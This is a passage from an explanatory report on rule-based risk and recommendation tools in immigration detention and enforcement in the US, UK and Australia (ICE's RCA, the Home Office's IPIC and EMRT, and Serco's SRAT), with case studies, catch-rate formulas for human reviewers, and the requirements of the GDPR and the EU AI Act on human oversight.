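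Detainees who lost on the statute could still challenge their detention on other grounds. District judges in the Fifth Circuit released three people, ruling that detention without a hearing violated the Constitution, and the government took those cases back to the Fifth Circuit. In Minnesota, FOX 9's *Can ICE hold detainees indefinitely?* found that most detainees were still winning release or bond hearings after the Eighth Circuit ruled for the government on detention without bond. They did so by arguing that their arrests were unconstitutional or that ICE had broken its own procedures. FOX 9 also reports that DHS violated hundreds of court orders to release people, so a favourable ruling did not always free the detainee promptly.

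A court can shorten a mistaken detention but cannot undo the time already spent in custody, and how long a petition takes varies a great deal. ICE detained Carlos Casanueva Ferro, a Cuban with a pending asylum application, in Nashville on 26 October 2026. His lawyers petitioned the same day, and a judge ordered his release on 5 November, after the government conceded that the Sixth Circuit's decision controlled the case. The Rio Times also describes the case of Eric Pérez Sánchez in California, who filed on 27 July and waited until 13 November for his order.

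The Supreme Court could restore the bond hearing or remove it nationwide. The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026) expects argument in early 2027 and a ruling by the end of June, and reports that the government was holding 66,000 people in July 2026. Two other disputes could narrow or widen what federal judges may do. In *Genalo v. Black* (2026), the Supreme Court will consider whether people whose convictions make detention mandatory must get a bond hearing once it becomes prolonged. Eakin's *Justices Urged To Deny Feds' Bid To Limit Immigrant Habeas* (2026) reported on 23 November that the government has also asked the court to make non-citizens wait until their removal cases end before they challenge the constitutionality of their detention, which could keep a person in custody for the whole case before any court considered that challenge.

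### What the RCA affects now

The last firm evidence of routine use is from fiscal year 2023, when ICE completed the RCA for about two thirds of the people it detained. The closed audit recommendation suggests that ICE later adopted a formal policy for the tool, and ICE would have had little need for one if it was abandoning the RCA. It is unclear whether officers still routinely complete the assessment in late 2026.

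Singh's case is a reason for doubt. If an officer had completed an RCA before ICE decided to detain him, the government's lawyers could have cited it as an individual assessment. Instead, they agreed that there had been none. Someone may have filled in the form later, during processing, but that would have been too late to influence the decision. This is one case, and offices have differed widely in how they use the tool.

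If ICE does still run the RCA, its influence depends on the legal basis for detention:

| Legal basis | Release decision left to ICE | Later check | What the RCA could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, section 1226(a) | Release, bond or detention | Bond hearing on request, and habeas | Release and the level of security in custody |
| Mandatory because of certain crimes, section 1226(c) | Almost none | Habeas | The level of security in custody |
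| Mandatory as an applicant for admission, section 1225(b) | Parole on narrow grounds | Habeas | The level of security in custody, and perhaps parole |

The first row still includes people who entered legally and then overstayed a visa, unless a conviction makes their detention mandatory. According to most appeals courts, it also includes many of the people who crossed the border illegally years ago, but ICE has been treating them as if they belonged in the third row. For them, the RCA's rating may now matter mainly inside the detention centre, because the versions with public rules also recommended how closely ICE should guard each person.

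## Accepting and rejecting recommendations in the UK Home Office tools

The Home Office, the British department responsible for immigration, uses IPIC to recommend people to its caseworkers for enforcement action. As at ICE, officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International, a London non-profit that campaigns on privacy. It spent almost a year on freedom of information requests and a complaint before the Home Office released redacted training materials in October 2024. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) combines these materials with documents from solicitors and the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) gives the public access to many of the manuals.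 Privacy International's account warrants some caution because the organisation is arguing a legal case against the Home Office and had to infer some of what the redactions hide.

The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016 and introduced a live version in October 2018. Like the RCA, it uses fixed rules, not machine learning. The department explained these "business rules" to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. According to an ICO decision notice, each rule includes or excludes cases on certain conditions and recommends a possible next action. IPIC was meant to save staff time searching for the next case to work on. It searches the department's records for people to act on, whereas the RCA assesses people officers have already arrested.

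### What IPIC takes in and what the caseworker sees

The Home Office's data protection impact assessment lists the information that IPIC uses. According to Privacy International, this includes a person's nationality, age, address, travel documents, criminal record, past detention and record of reporting to the authorities. IPIC also uses electronic tag data, markers of vulnerability such as a threat of self-harm, and "barriers" to removal such as a pending asylum claim. Before IPIC applies its rules, another system organises the live cases into a database with ten filters.

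An official with manager access then sets up a working group for one type of action and assigns caseworkers to it. In several versions of the tool, users can filter the queue by age or nationality, and in some by the date people are due to report. The caseworker opens a case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers, harm, family and vulnerability. In removal cases, the caseworker should also check the Home Office's main case databases, CID and Atlas, before deciding whether IPIC has picked the right person.

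This check can catch some mistakes. Suppose a man claimed asylum last week and IPIC, using older data, recommends him for removal. A caseworker who opens Atlas will see the claim and can reject the recommendation. But if an official recorded the claim under someone else's name, Atlas will probably contain the same error as IPIC, because IPIC also uses Home Office records. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to thousands of cases in which Home Office records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

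### How close IPIC comes to detention

In 2023 Privacy International asked the Home Office which immigration processes involved IPIC. The department denied using it for applications to enter or stay in Britain, or for decisions to order removal, grant immigration bail or set bail conditions. (Immigration bail lets someone liable to detention live in the community under conditions such as regular reporting.) The denial, as the complaint quotes it, does not mention detention.

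The Home Office had already linked IPIC to detention in its reply to an official inspection carried out between October 2018 and January 2019. It said IPIC would supply reporting centres with cases for three actions: voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they come in to report. IPIC would send each case to the centre "at the optimum time to undertake the proposed action".

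That reply is now several years old. A user guide for the reporting-centre rules dates from November 2023, so the Home Office was apparently still using IPIC at reporting centres then, though not necessarily for the same actions. Privacy International reports that a law firm's client files confirm the link with detention, but the public version of the complaint omits the details. Privacy International also thinks IPIC recommends detention or removal for Europeans whose applications to the EU Settlement Scheme have failed. (The scheme lets EU citizens who were living in Britain before Brexit stay.) The evidence for this is weaker, because the Home Office redacted the recommended action and Privacy International inferred it from other documents.

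IPIC is more clearly linked to removal. One set of rules covers preparations for removal, and the Home Office's equality assessment describes using IPIC's filters to find people for charter flights. A Home Office contract with a software supplier, BJSS, defined the "interventions" that IPIC recommends as tasks that staff could perform "to facilitate removal from the UK". IPIC also recommends which people on bail should report digitally. The Home Office could still deny that IPIC sets bail conditions, because the condition is to report and doing so digitally is only a way of meeting it.

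The Home Office says that IPIC only prioritises work, and the regulator accepted this in its November 2024 decision. Privacy International replies that choosing a case for a particular enforcement action leads towards that action. Both descriptions can be accurate, because IPIC does not decide whether detaining someone is lawful or necessary, but it can determine whose detention an official considers and when.

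### What happens when the caseworker clicks

The caseworker can accept or reject a recommendation and, except in cases about sharing data with other public bodies, put it on hold. The rule that only a rejection needs a reason applies to all six sets of business rules that Privacy International examined. The guidance and the time allowed for second thoughts differ:

| Type of case | Recommended action | What the caseworker should check first | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
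|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Steps towards removal | IPIC's data, CID and Atlas | 5 days | 20 days |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme application | Redacted, possibly detention or removal | No explicit instruction | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
| Digital reporting | Reporting by digital means | Personal details, and whether the recommendation is appropriate | 5 days | 20 days |
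| Reporting centre | Voluntary departure, emergency travel document or detention on reporting | No explicit instruction | 5 days | 20 days |
| Tracing people who have absconded | Redacted | IPIC's data, CID and Atlas | 5 days | 20 days |
| Sanctions | Sharing data with other public bodies | IPIC's data, CID and other databases | Unclear | Unclear |

The guide for reporting centres shows caseworkers how to accept or reject a recommendation, but not how to judge whether someone is suitable for detention, which may be where they most need guidance. They may get that guidance from the Home Office's general policies on detention.

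Rejecting a recommendation sometimes takes less work than the phrase "written explanation" suggests. In removal cases, the caseworker picks a reason from a drop-down menu, which includes "reason not listed", and can leave the box for further comments empty. But the caseworker must also update CID or Atlas so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. For a caseworker with many cases, this update may discourage rejection more than the menu does.

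The Home Office sensibly asks caseworkers why they reject recommendations. According to the training materials, their reasons help staff find faults in the rules or the data. If twenty caseworkers reject recommendations because the people have pending appeals, the team that maintains IPIC can look for a fault in how it handles appeals. Wrongly accepted recommendations could reveal the same fault, but IPIC doesn't collect reasons for acceptances.

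In sanctions cases, managers should tell the team responsible for the rules if caseworkers have rejected "too many cases", a phrase the disclosed guide does not define. A manager could use such a warning to get a bad rule corrected or to pressure caseworkers who reject more recommendations than their colleagues. ICE's response to frequent overrides shows the danger of treating disagreement as a fault without checking who was right.

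Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) calls the unequal requirement to give reasons a "design nudge" that discourages proper scrutiny. It says the same about the time limits, because caseworkers have longer to reconsider a rejection than an acceptance. The argument about time is weaker, because the Home Office may want to act on accepted recommendations soon, while reopening a rejected one later does little harm to its operations. Still, a caseworker who accepts a removal recommendation by mistake has only five days to correct it in IPIC.

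### Effort and blame

Reviewers may accept wrong advice to save effort or to avoid blame, and IPIC's design gives caseworkers both incentives. In a removal case, accepting a recommendation takes less work within IPIC than rejecting it. Rejecting it also leaves a record of the tool's selection and the official's reason for turning it down. If the person later disappears, a manager can question that reason, whereas a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation has given no reason that could be questioned.

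Caseworkers also have to give a reason for putting a case on hold. One option is to refer the case to a manager, which is useful for a caseworker who is unsure. But under the removal guide, a hold is temporary, so the caseworker eventually has to accept or reject the recommendation.

Most of the known recommendations are for enforcement, so it is usually the official who decides against enforcement who has to explain the decision. At ICE, an officer who wanted to detain someone could also have to explain, as long as the RCA still recommended release. Digital reporting is a partial exception in Britain, since it may be easier for some people than travelling to a reporting centre. Accepting and rejecting also involve more similar amounts of work there. A caseworker who accepts the recommendation has to set up digital reporting separately, so rejecting it could sometimes be quicker.

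The Home Office similarly told the regulator that accepting any IPIC recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. This gives them another chance to notice a mistake, unless they rely on the caseworker's check.

The sanctions cases have a stronger second check. The Home Office suspended these sanctions in April 2018 after the Windrush scandal, in which it had wrongly treated long-settled Commonwealth migrants as illegal. It reinstated the sanctions three months later with added safeguards. Managers later told inspectors that staff sampled 100 cases a month to see whether the business rules were working, and checked each match by hand before another department considered a sanction. Under the IPIC guide for these cases, a manager must also sample accepted and rejected recommendations before approving the caseworkers' decisions.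 Privacy International does not mention such sampling in its description of the reporting-centre guide, although detention can do far more harm than a sanction such as a hospital bill.

### EMRT and the GPS tag

EMRT deals with people outside detention. The Home Office must electronically monitor people on immigration bail who face deportation, unless this would breach their human rights or be impractical. Many wear a GPS ankle tag. The official aims are to reduce absconding and help the department remove more foreign national offenders. In spring 2022, when the GPS service was less than six months old, *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring* found that the Home Office could not yet show it was achieving either aim. The inspectors also reported staff shortages and a lack of training at the office that manages the tags.

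The Home Office started using EMRT that November for its quarterly reviews of each tag. The training materials that Privacy International cites show that the tool left much of the work to the caseworker:

1. The caseworker collects information about the person's offence, vulnerabilities, barriers to removal and compliance with bail, and about flat batteries or tampering with the strap.
2. The caseworker enters an identification number, and the form fills in details such as the person's name, gender and sentence, which the caseworker should check. It also adds a "harm score" linked to the offence.
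3. The caseworker records any vulnerability and whether there is enough evidence for it. If the evidence justifies a change of device, the caseworker confirms that a sufficiently senior official made the request, and the tool goes straight to a recommendation.
4. In other cases, the caseworker adds more about the person's compliance with bail before the tool makes its recommendation.

A green recommendation means moving the person from an ankle tag to a handheld device, and a red one means keeping the tag. The handheld device also tracks the person's location day and night, and requires a fingerprint scan several times a day.

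Harm scores go up to 600 and fall into five tiers. A score in the second tier, which starts at 400, usually corresponds to a six-year prison sentence and implies at least 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device. Privacy International found no document explaining how the tool calculates the score. If caseworkers do not know either, they can confirm the offence and the sentence but cannot tell whether the score should be 390 or 410, which fall in different tiers. The Home Office's bail policy describes the scores and periods as indicative, so officials may be able to depart from them.

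Neither recommendation ends GPS tracking. This conflicts with the bail policy, under which the automated rules can also help decide whether someone should have no device at all. Suppose a woman has evidence that constant tracking is making her severely ill and should stop. A red recommendation keeps her on the ankle tag, and a green one moves her to the handheld device. According to Privacy International, the caseworker can only accept or reject the recommendation, so even an attentive reviewer could not end the tracking within the tool. If she were in the second tier and stayed on the devices for the full 42 months, she would have about 14 quarterly reviews with this limitation. Her lawyer could ask the Home Office to end the tracking, and a separate legal team would consider the request without EMRT.

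The compliance record may also be unreliable. Privacy International says that an unpublished policy appears to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. A lost signal could then count against someone who has done nothing wrong. The caseworker could catch the mistake only by finding out why the tag lost contact.

It is unclear how long the Home Office used EMRT. The department said it used the tool in every quarterly review, and it carried out 1,768 of these between 22 May and 14 August 2023. It later said it had dropped the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. In giving this reason, the department did not say whether the tool's recommendations were right.

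But in May 2024 the Home Office wrote to the law firm Wilson Solicitors that an official had used a support tool when reviewing a client's tag. Privacy International treats the letter as a contradiction, but the public version hides the date of the review, which could have taken place before August 2023. The January 2025 bail policy still allows the Home Office to use such a tool.

### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

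On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the Information Commissioner to investigate IPIC and EMRT. It argues that the human review is inadequate and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which UK data protection rules restrict. It also objects that people are not told when the Home Office uses IPIC in their cases. A man detained at a reporting centre would therefore not know to ask whether IPIC had selected him, or whether it had used the right records. Privacy International wants the Commissioner to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to make their use lawful.

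The Home Office says that IPIC makes recommendations and people make the decisions. During the earlier dispute over documents, it told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. The digital reporting guide partly supports this, because under it caseworkers should accept a recommendation only if they think it is appropriate.

The regulator sided with the Home Office in that dispute. On 11 November 2024, it found that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone. Privacy International points out that the Home Office's own impact assessment had accepted that it did. The regulator did not explain its finding or examine how thorough the human review was. The decision was about whether the Home Office had to release documents under freedom of information law,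 and the regulator treated compliance with data protection law as a separate matter. The decision therefore did not settle the issues in the later complaint.

### Measuring how many errors caseworkers catch

The argument that caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations uncritically is based largely on the design of the screens and the guidance. These show that accepting recommendations is often easier than rejecting them, but not how many caseworkers accept them for that reason. Some may check every file carefully and find the drop-down menu only a minor nuisance.

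The Home Office has some of the data it would need to find out. IPIC can produce reports on all activity over a week, a month or six months, separated by type of recommendation. Managers can therefore see how many recommendations their staff accept and reject. To estimate the catch rate, the department would also need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of each. Let *A* be the number of accepted recommendations and *w* the share of them that the reviewers find to be wrong. Let *R* be the number of rejected recommendations and *r* the share of them that caseworkers were right to reject. Then:

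Catch rate = *Rr* / (*Rr* + *Aw*)

Suppose caseworkers accept 950 recommendations and reject 50. Reviewers estimate that 4 percent of the acceptances were wrong, which makes 38 missed errors, and that 60 percent of the rejections were right, which makes 30 errors caught. The catch rate is 30 out of 68, or about 44 percent. Reviewers who sampled only rejections would find that most were right, but would not find the 38 errors that caseworkers missed.

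The sample also has to be large enough. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about 13 percent of the time, so a single monthly sample without errors from the sanctions team would prove little. A year of monthly samples, or 1,200 cases, should contain about 24 errors.

The Home Office says it tests IPIC every year on a random sample of data from one of its rules or features, but it did not explain to Privacy International what the test involves. A test of whether the software applies its rules correctly would not measure whether caseworkers notice when a rule gives the wrong result.

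Old decisions would be harder to check because the Home Office keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data from IPIC. An auditor who looked at a three-year-old acceptance would find no recorded reason for it and would have to reconstruct the case from other databases, which officials may have updated since.

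## Security ratings inside Australian detention centres

A British caseworker who doubts an IPIC recommendation can at least compare it with the Home Office's main databases. At Villawood, a detention centre in Sydney, officers repeatedly handcuffed a man whose file wrongly listed multiple sexual assaults. The false entry stayed in his file for 20 months. The Security Risk Assessment Tool (SRAT) rated him "high" risk, and this rating influenced which compound he lived in and whether officers handcuffed him on trips to court or hospital.

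Serco, which then ran Australia's detention centres, developed the SRAT, and its staff carried out the assessments. *Use of force in immigration detention* (2019), the Australian Human Rights Commission's inquiry into 14 complaints, traces the tool to disturbances at two centres in 2011. A review of those events called on Serco to carry out the risk assessments its contract required. The immigration department approved the tool's first version in April 2012. An audit completed the next month found too little evidence behind Serco's risk assessments.

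### From incident reports to a rating

When something happens in a centre, Serco staff write a report and assign it to one of 32 incident types. The SRAT counts each person's incidents of each type, both since they entered detention and in the last three months. It uses these counts to score seven indicators:

| Indicator | Incidents that count towards it |
|---|---|
| Aggression | Abusive or aggressive behaviour, use of force |
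| Violence | Any type of assault |
| Demonstration | Protest in the centre, refusing food or fluids |
| Disorder | Damage, disturbance, riot |
| Escape | Escapes and attempts |
| Contraband | Contraband, weapons |
| Self-harm | Threats, attempts and actual self-harm |

The software weights the indicators and combines them. A later version added criminal history, immigration status, signs that someone might escape, and intelligence reports. The software produces seven ratings. Five cover particular risks, such as escape or violence, and the other two guide where staff house the person and how they escort them outside. *Risky business of using algorithms in immigration detention*, an article in the New South Wales Law Society's journal, LSJ, gives the levels as low, medium, high and extreme.

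The department refused to give the Australian Human Rights Commission the tool or its weightings, arguing that detainees who knew the criteria might hide bad traits. The Commission had to work from a Serco slide presentation and some completed assessments, so it could not recalculate anyone's rating.

Some of the categories are too broad to support a judgement about danger. "Abusive/aggressive behaviour" covers both swearing at an officer and physical aggression short of assault, and the tool counts both the same way. "Use of force" means force that Serco used on the detainee. If officers handcuff someone because of a high rating and record it as a use of force, the handcuffing could help keep the rating high. The Border Force, which is responsible for the centres, told LSJ that an assessment includes every incident a person was involved in, even as the alleged victim. It is unclear how much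 those incidents add to the score.

The Commission came across one such loop. After staff refused to let a man go on excursions, he held several peaceful sit-down protests. The protests appear to have earned him a high rating for demonstration, which contributed to a high escort rating that disqualified him from excursions. A reviewer who checked only whether the protests had taken place would have found the record accurate.

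### Handcuffs by default

A detainee with a high escort rating is normally handcuffed on escorted trips. Serco prepares an order for each trip, which needs the department's approval if the rating is high or extreme. A Detention Superintendent can override the rating for transport and escorts. In April 2018 the department reminded superintendents to keep a full record of their reasons for any override.

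From May 2015, a person could also be rated high risk without any calculation. The department told Serco to treat physically fit single adults as high risk for their first 30 days, and for longer if they had a history of violence or escape. In its slides, Serco anticipated "scrutiny over arbitrary risk assessments". The department later cut the period to 28 days and exempted people staff already knew enough about.

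Serco justified the rule by saying that many escapes happened early and involved people with low ratings. Its figures show 249 escapes between January 2010 and August 2015. Of these, 75 happened in the first 30 days, and 66 of those involved people rated low or medium. The Australian Human Rights Commission compared the 66 with more than 45,000 people who had arrived by boat and spent time in detention, and calculated about one such escape for every 680 people. The rate would be higher among the single adults the rule covers, because the 45,000 includes everyone who came by boat.

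The Commission also noted that people rated low or medium accounted for almost two thirds of the escapes after seven months in detention (48 of 77), although staff had had plenty of time to assess them by then. Whether these escapes reflect a failure of the ratings depends on how many people had each rating. For example, if 900 of 1,000 long-term detainees were rated low or medium and 100 were rated higher, about 5 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second would have escaped, and the ratings would have separated lower-risk from higher-risk people quite well. The published figures do not include the number of people with each rating, and some of the escapes happened before the SRAT existed.

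People with low ratings were sometimes handcuffed. Serco kept one man in handcuffs for more than 12 hours of flights because he was travelling with others who required restraints, although his own assessment did not justify them. In another operation, officers restrained a 46-year-old father who had a low rating.

Approval could also be a weak check. In 2014, Serco officers kept handcuffs over a man's deep wrist wound for eight and a half hours during a transfer to Western Australia. The department first produced an email that Serco had sent three and a half hours after officers handcuffed him. It listed 13 people approved for restraints, with no reasons. The department later said that a regional manager had approved the restraints, but not in writing.

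In Britain, by contrast, a 2016 Home Office order set a presumption against restraining detainees under escort and required an individual assessment for every trip, even to a regular appointment.

### How a misread charge led to handcuffs

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mr VA v Commonwealth of Australia (Department of Home Affairs)* (2023) covers two years of one man's security ratings. Mr VA, a pseudonym, was homeless and sleeping on trains when police charged him in November 2016 with exposing himself on one. The department cancelled his visa and detained him at Villawood. His high rating came from a misread criminal charge, not from his conduct in detention, where he had caused no incidents.

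The law made it an offence to commit an act of indecency "with or towards" someone aged 16 or over. Police charged him with an act towards a 38-year-old, but some court documents shortened the offence to an act "with" a person. The SRAT also did not distinguish a charge from a conviction.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2016 | Serco rates him low for placement but high for escorts, mainly because of the 28-day rule |
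| 10 March 2017 | Serco enters "MULTIPLE" beside "Sexual Assault" in his criminal history, and his ratings for criminal profile, violence and placement become high |
| 8 August 2017 | A court acquits him of the first two charges, and a Border Force officer reports this by email the next day |
| 28 August 2017 | Serco reassesses him but overlooks the email |
| 1 September 2017 | A court convicts him of one minor exposure offence from a second set of charges and imposes neither prison nor a fine |
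| 30 October 2017 | Serco answers his complaint by calling the rating "appropriate at this time" |
| 16 November 2017 | Another detainee beats him, and officers handcuff him for the trip to hospital |
| 20 November 2018 | Serco lowers his placement and escort ratings to medium |

An informed reviewer could have stopped the error on 10 March 2017. The comments on the same form described charges of indecency and exposure, with no conviction for either and no mention of multiple sexual assaults. A reviewer who noticed the mismatch could have asked for the court notice, which set out the actual allegation, but would have needed to know enough criminal law to see why "with" and "towards" mattered. A superintendent who saw only the high rating had no reason to ask for the notice.

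Serco was supposed to repeat the assessment monthly after the first month, but three months passed between his first and second assessments. So the default rating, meant to last 28 days, seems to have stayed in place well into the new year.

Officers handcuffed one detainee three times in his first 28 days, nine times between then and 1 September 2017, and 17 times in the following ten and a half months. On 14 of those 17 occasions, they were taking him to a counselling service for survivors of torture and trauma. In August 2018 he refused the handcuffs and missed a medical appointment. Serco offered him larger handcuffs when he complained that they hurt and asked for a meaningful review of his security rating.

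The department told the Australian Human Rights Commission that the Border Force approves restraints case by case and that the SRAT is only one factor. The Commission replied that nobody had done that wider analysis for Mr VA. His risk of self-harm was low and he had never damaged property. The Commission found that the handcuffing after 1 September 2017 was inhumane treatment, and that he might have avoided the assault if Serco had moved him to a lower-security compound.

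The man who attacked Mr VA told officers he believed Mr VA had committed sex offences. The Commission could not establish where the man got that idea.

### What a reviewer can catch when the data are wrong

More careful reading of the SRAT's output would not have revealed the acquittal, because Serco had not entered it. A simple formula shows how errors of this kind limit review:

Catch rate = (1 − *d*)*k* + *dvs*

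Here *d* is the share of wrong ratings caused by false or missing data, and *k* is the share of the other errors that reviewers catch. For the data errors, *v* is how often reviewers open the original documents, and *s* is how often they then recognise the mistake. Suppose *d* is 60 percent, *k* is 80 percent and *s* is 90 percent. Reviewers then catch 32 percent of all wrong ratings if they never open the documents, and 59 percent if they open them in half of the data-error cases.

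Nobody has published *d* for the SRAT. The nearest evidence concerns the Community Protection Assessment Tool (CPAT), which department officials use when deciding whether to hold someone in detention or place them in the community. In 2016 the consulting firm EY checked 118 pilot cases and found problems with 290 individual ratings (21 percent). The rating for criminality was wrong in 14 percent of cases. EY thought case managers sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge these questions required.

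Of the wrong criminality ratings, 41 percent (about seven people) were too high and 59 percent (about ten people) were too low. A detainee has no reason to complain about a rating that is too low, so an agency that relies on complaints will learn of only some of its mistakes.

Mr VA's CPAT also wrongly described his charges as involving violence and a minor. It rated him a high risk to the community and recommended detention, and the responsible official did not depart from that recommendation. A second CPAT in November 2017 repeated the error after the courts had decided the charges. He spent three years and four months in detention, although the offence carried a maximum of six months in prison. The Australian Human Rights Commission found his detention after 1 September 2017 arbitrary.

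The department repeated the false record in November 2018, when it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside reviewer of long detentions, that a court had convicted Mr VA of both original charges. The Ombudsman made no recommendation. After a later report with the correct record, the Ombudsman urged the department to speed up its consideration of his case. More time had passed by then, so the correction may not be the only reason for the change.

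Criminal records matter for most of the people the SRAT rates. According to figures quoted by LSJ, 777 of the 872 people in detention facilities at the end of 2023 (89 percent) had a criminal history.

### Challenging a rating

Staff do not routinely tell detainees their ratings. Mr VA obtained his assessment through a freedom of information request and, on 19 November 2018, complained about its false sexual assault entry. Serco lowered his ratings the next day. He had complained unsuccessfully a year earlier, when he could object to being called high risk but could not point to the false entry.

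Even then, Serco claimed in its written reply that the information had been accurate at the time, and did not tell him that his rating had changed. Jonathan Hall Spence, a lawyer who has represented detainees, said in the Justice and Equity Centre's *Australian immigration detainees’ lives controlled by secret rating system developed by Serco* that there was no process for having a rating reviewed or overturned. Staff could change ratings, and sometimes did, but a detainee had no reliable way to make them look at the evidence.

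Records of complaints were also uneven. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Monitoring Immigration Detention January to June 2020* recommended better records. The department acknowledged the concern but only "noted" the recommendation, while accepting the report's other two.

### Reviews and replies up to 2026

Inspections have raised wider concerns consistent with Mr VA's complaint. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Risk management in immigration detention* (2019) drew on visits to four facilities in the second half of 2018. The Commission warned that inaccurate assessments could lead to restrictions that people's circumstances did not warrant, and found that the use of restraints during escorts had become routine.

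The department did not accept that any of the treatment in the 14 use-of-force complaints breached human rights, but it changed some internal policies and agreed to review the SRAT. In November 2019, researchers at Griffith University concluded that the tool was "not borne out of sound scientific research". According to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Flawed immigration detention risk assessment tool can’t be upgraded*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the Border Force had not collected enough good data to replace the SRAT with a better model. The poor records that made individual ratings unreliable therefore also made it harder to build a new tool.

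In its 2023 reply on Mr VA, the department admitted that his SRAT had been "incorrect at times" and blamed human error for the missed acquittal. It refused to apologise but agreed to explore training to help the officials who complete the CPAT interpret court and police information. The Australian Human Rights Commission had also recommended a new assessment whenever criminal charges end, and a clear distinction between charges and convictions. The department said it had already dealt with both. But it also said that existing requirements meant Serco should have reviewed Mr VA's rating when the acquittal became known, so a written duty to reassess had not ensured that Serco did so.

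Serco has since lost the contract. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Post Visit Summary Villawood Immigration Detention Centre and Miowera Village* (2025), Secure Journeys was due to replace it in stages during 2025. It is unclear whether Secure Journeys uses the SRAT.

A tool that counts incidents would face a different data problem at Villawood now. Staff told monitors who visited in March 2026 that recorded incidents had been falling. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Post Visit Summary Villawood Immigration Detention Centre and Miowera Village (APOD)* (2026) reports that most of the detainees who spoke to the monitors feared for their safety, and some staff were worried about their own. Many security cameras were not working. Staff rotated between compounds, which made it harder to get to know detainees. If recorded incidents fell because staff were missing violence or not recording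 it, a tool like the SRAT would rate some dangerous people too low, and a reviewer who checked the ratings against the incident log would find that they matched.

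## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Suppose an immigration officer receives 100 recommendations to detain, accepts 97 of them and spends two minutes on each. The officer could have rejected any of them, so the agency would call every detention a human decision. European, British and American law use different tests for whether the agency is right.

These figures do not show how many wrong recommendations the officer caught, and none of the three legal systems requires officers to catch a minimum share of them. Their rules mostly concern how the officer reached the decision and what the agency did to make a proper review possible.

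### Scores and decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Detention clearly has legal effects. The article covers automated processing of any kind, so it would apply to a points system like the RCA as well as to machine learning. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An immigration authority would probably rely on the last.

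In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said an agency cannot escape the rule by having an official click a button, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In their view, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count as a reviewer.

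The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA outlined to OQ how it calculated scores but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

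According to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. That would help a detainee who does not know a score exists.

It is less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both produces the score and makes the decision. The circumvention argument depended on a separate company producing the score for the bank. A court could extend that argument to a single immigration department, or ask only whether the officer's own decision was "solely" automated. The CJEU also did not specify how much influence is "strong", or what a bank employee would have to do to make the decision their own.

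### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision in which a human is genuinely involved. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires those who build and use high-risk tools to ensure human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess the security, health or irregular migration risk posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered a member state. A tool that predicts whether a migrant will abscond would probably qualify. The list also covers lie detectors, AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and some systems for identifying people.

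Some listed tools can avoid the high-risk label if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But a listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk. Predicting someone's behaviour from their personal data is profiling, so an authority could not avoid the duties by arguing that an officer signs the detention order.

Older tools may also fall outside the Act, because its introductory text excludes software that runs only on rules written by people. The RCA and IPIC both work this way, so similar tools in the EU would probably not be covered, even if the human review is weak.

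Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency using the tool to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

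Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors it must catch. An authority might warn its officers about automation bias and treat the warning as compliance, although the research Green cites suggests the bias persists after training and explicit instructions.

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Migration, border, asylum and law enforcement authorities are exempt where this rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. The two-person rule never covered detention scores, so the exemption has little bearing on them. The exemption could matter if a camera wrongly matched a passer-by to someone with a removal order and a single officer accepted the match.

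None of these duties applies to migration tools yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

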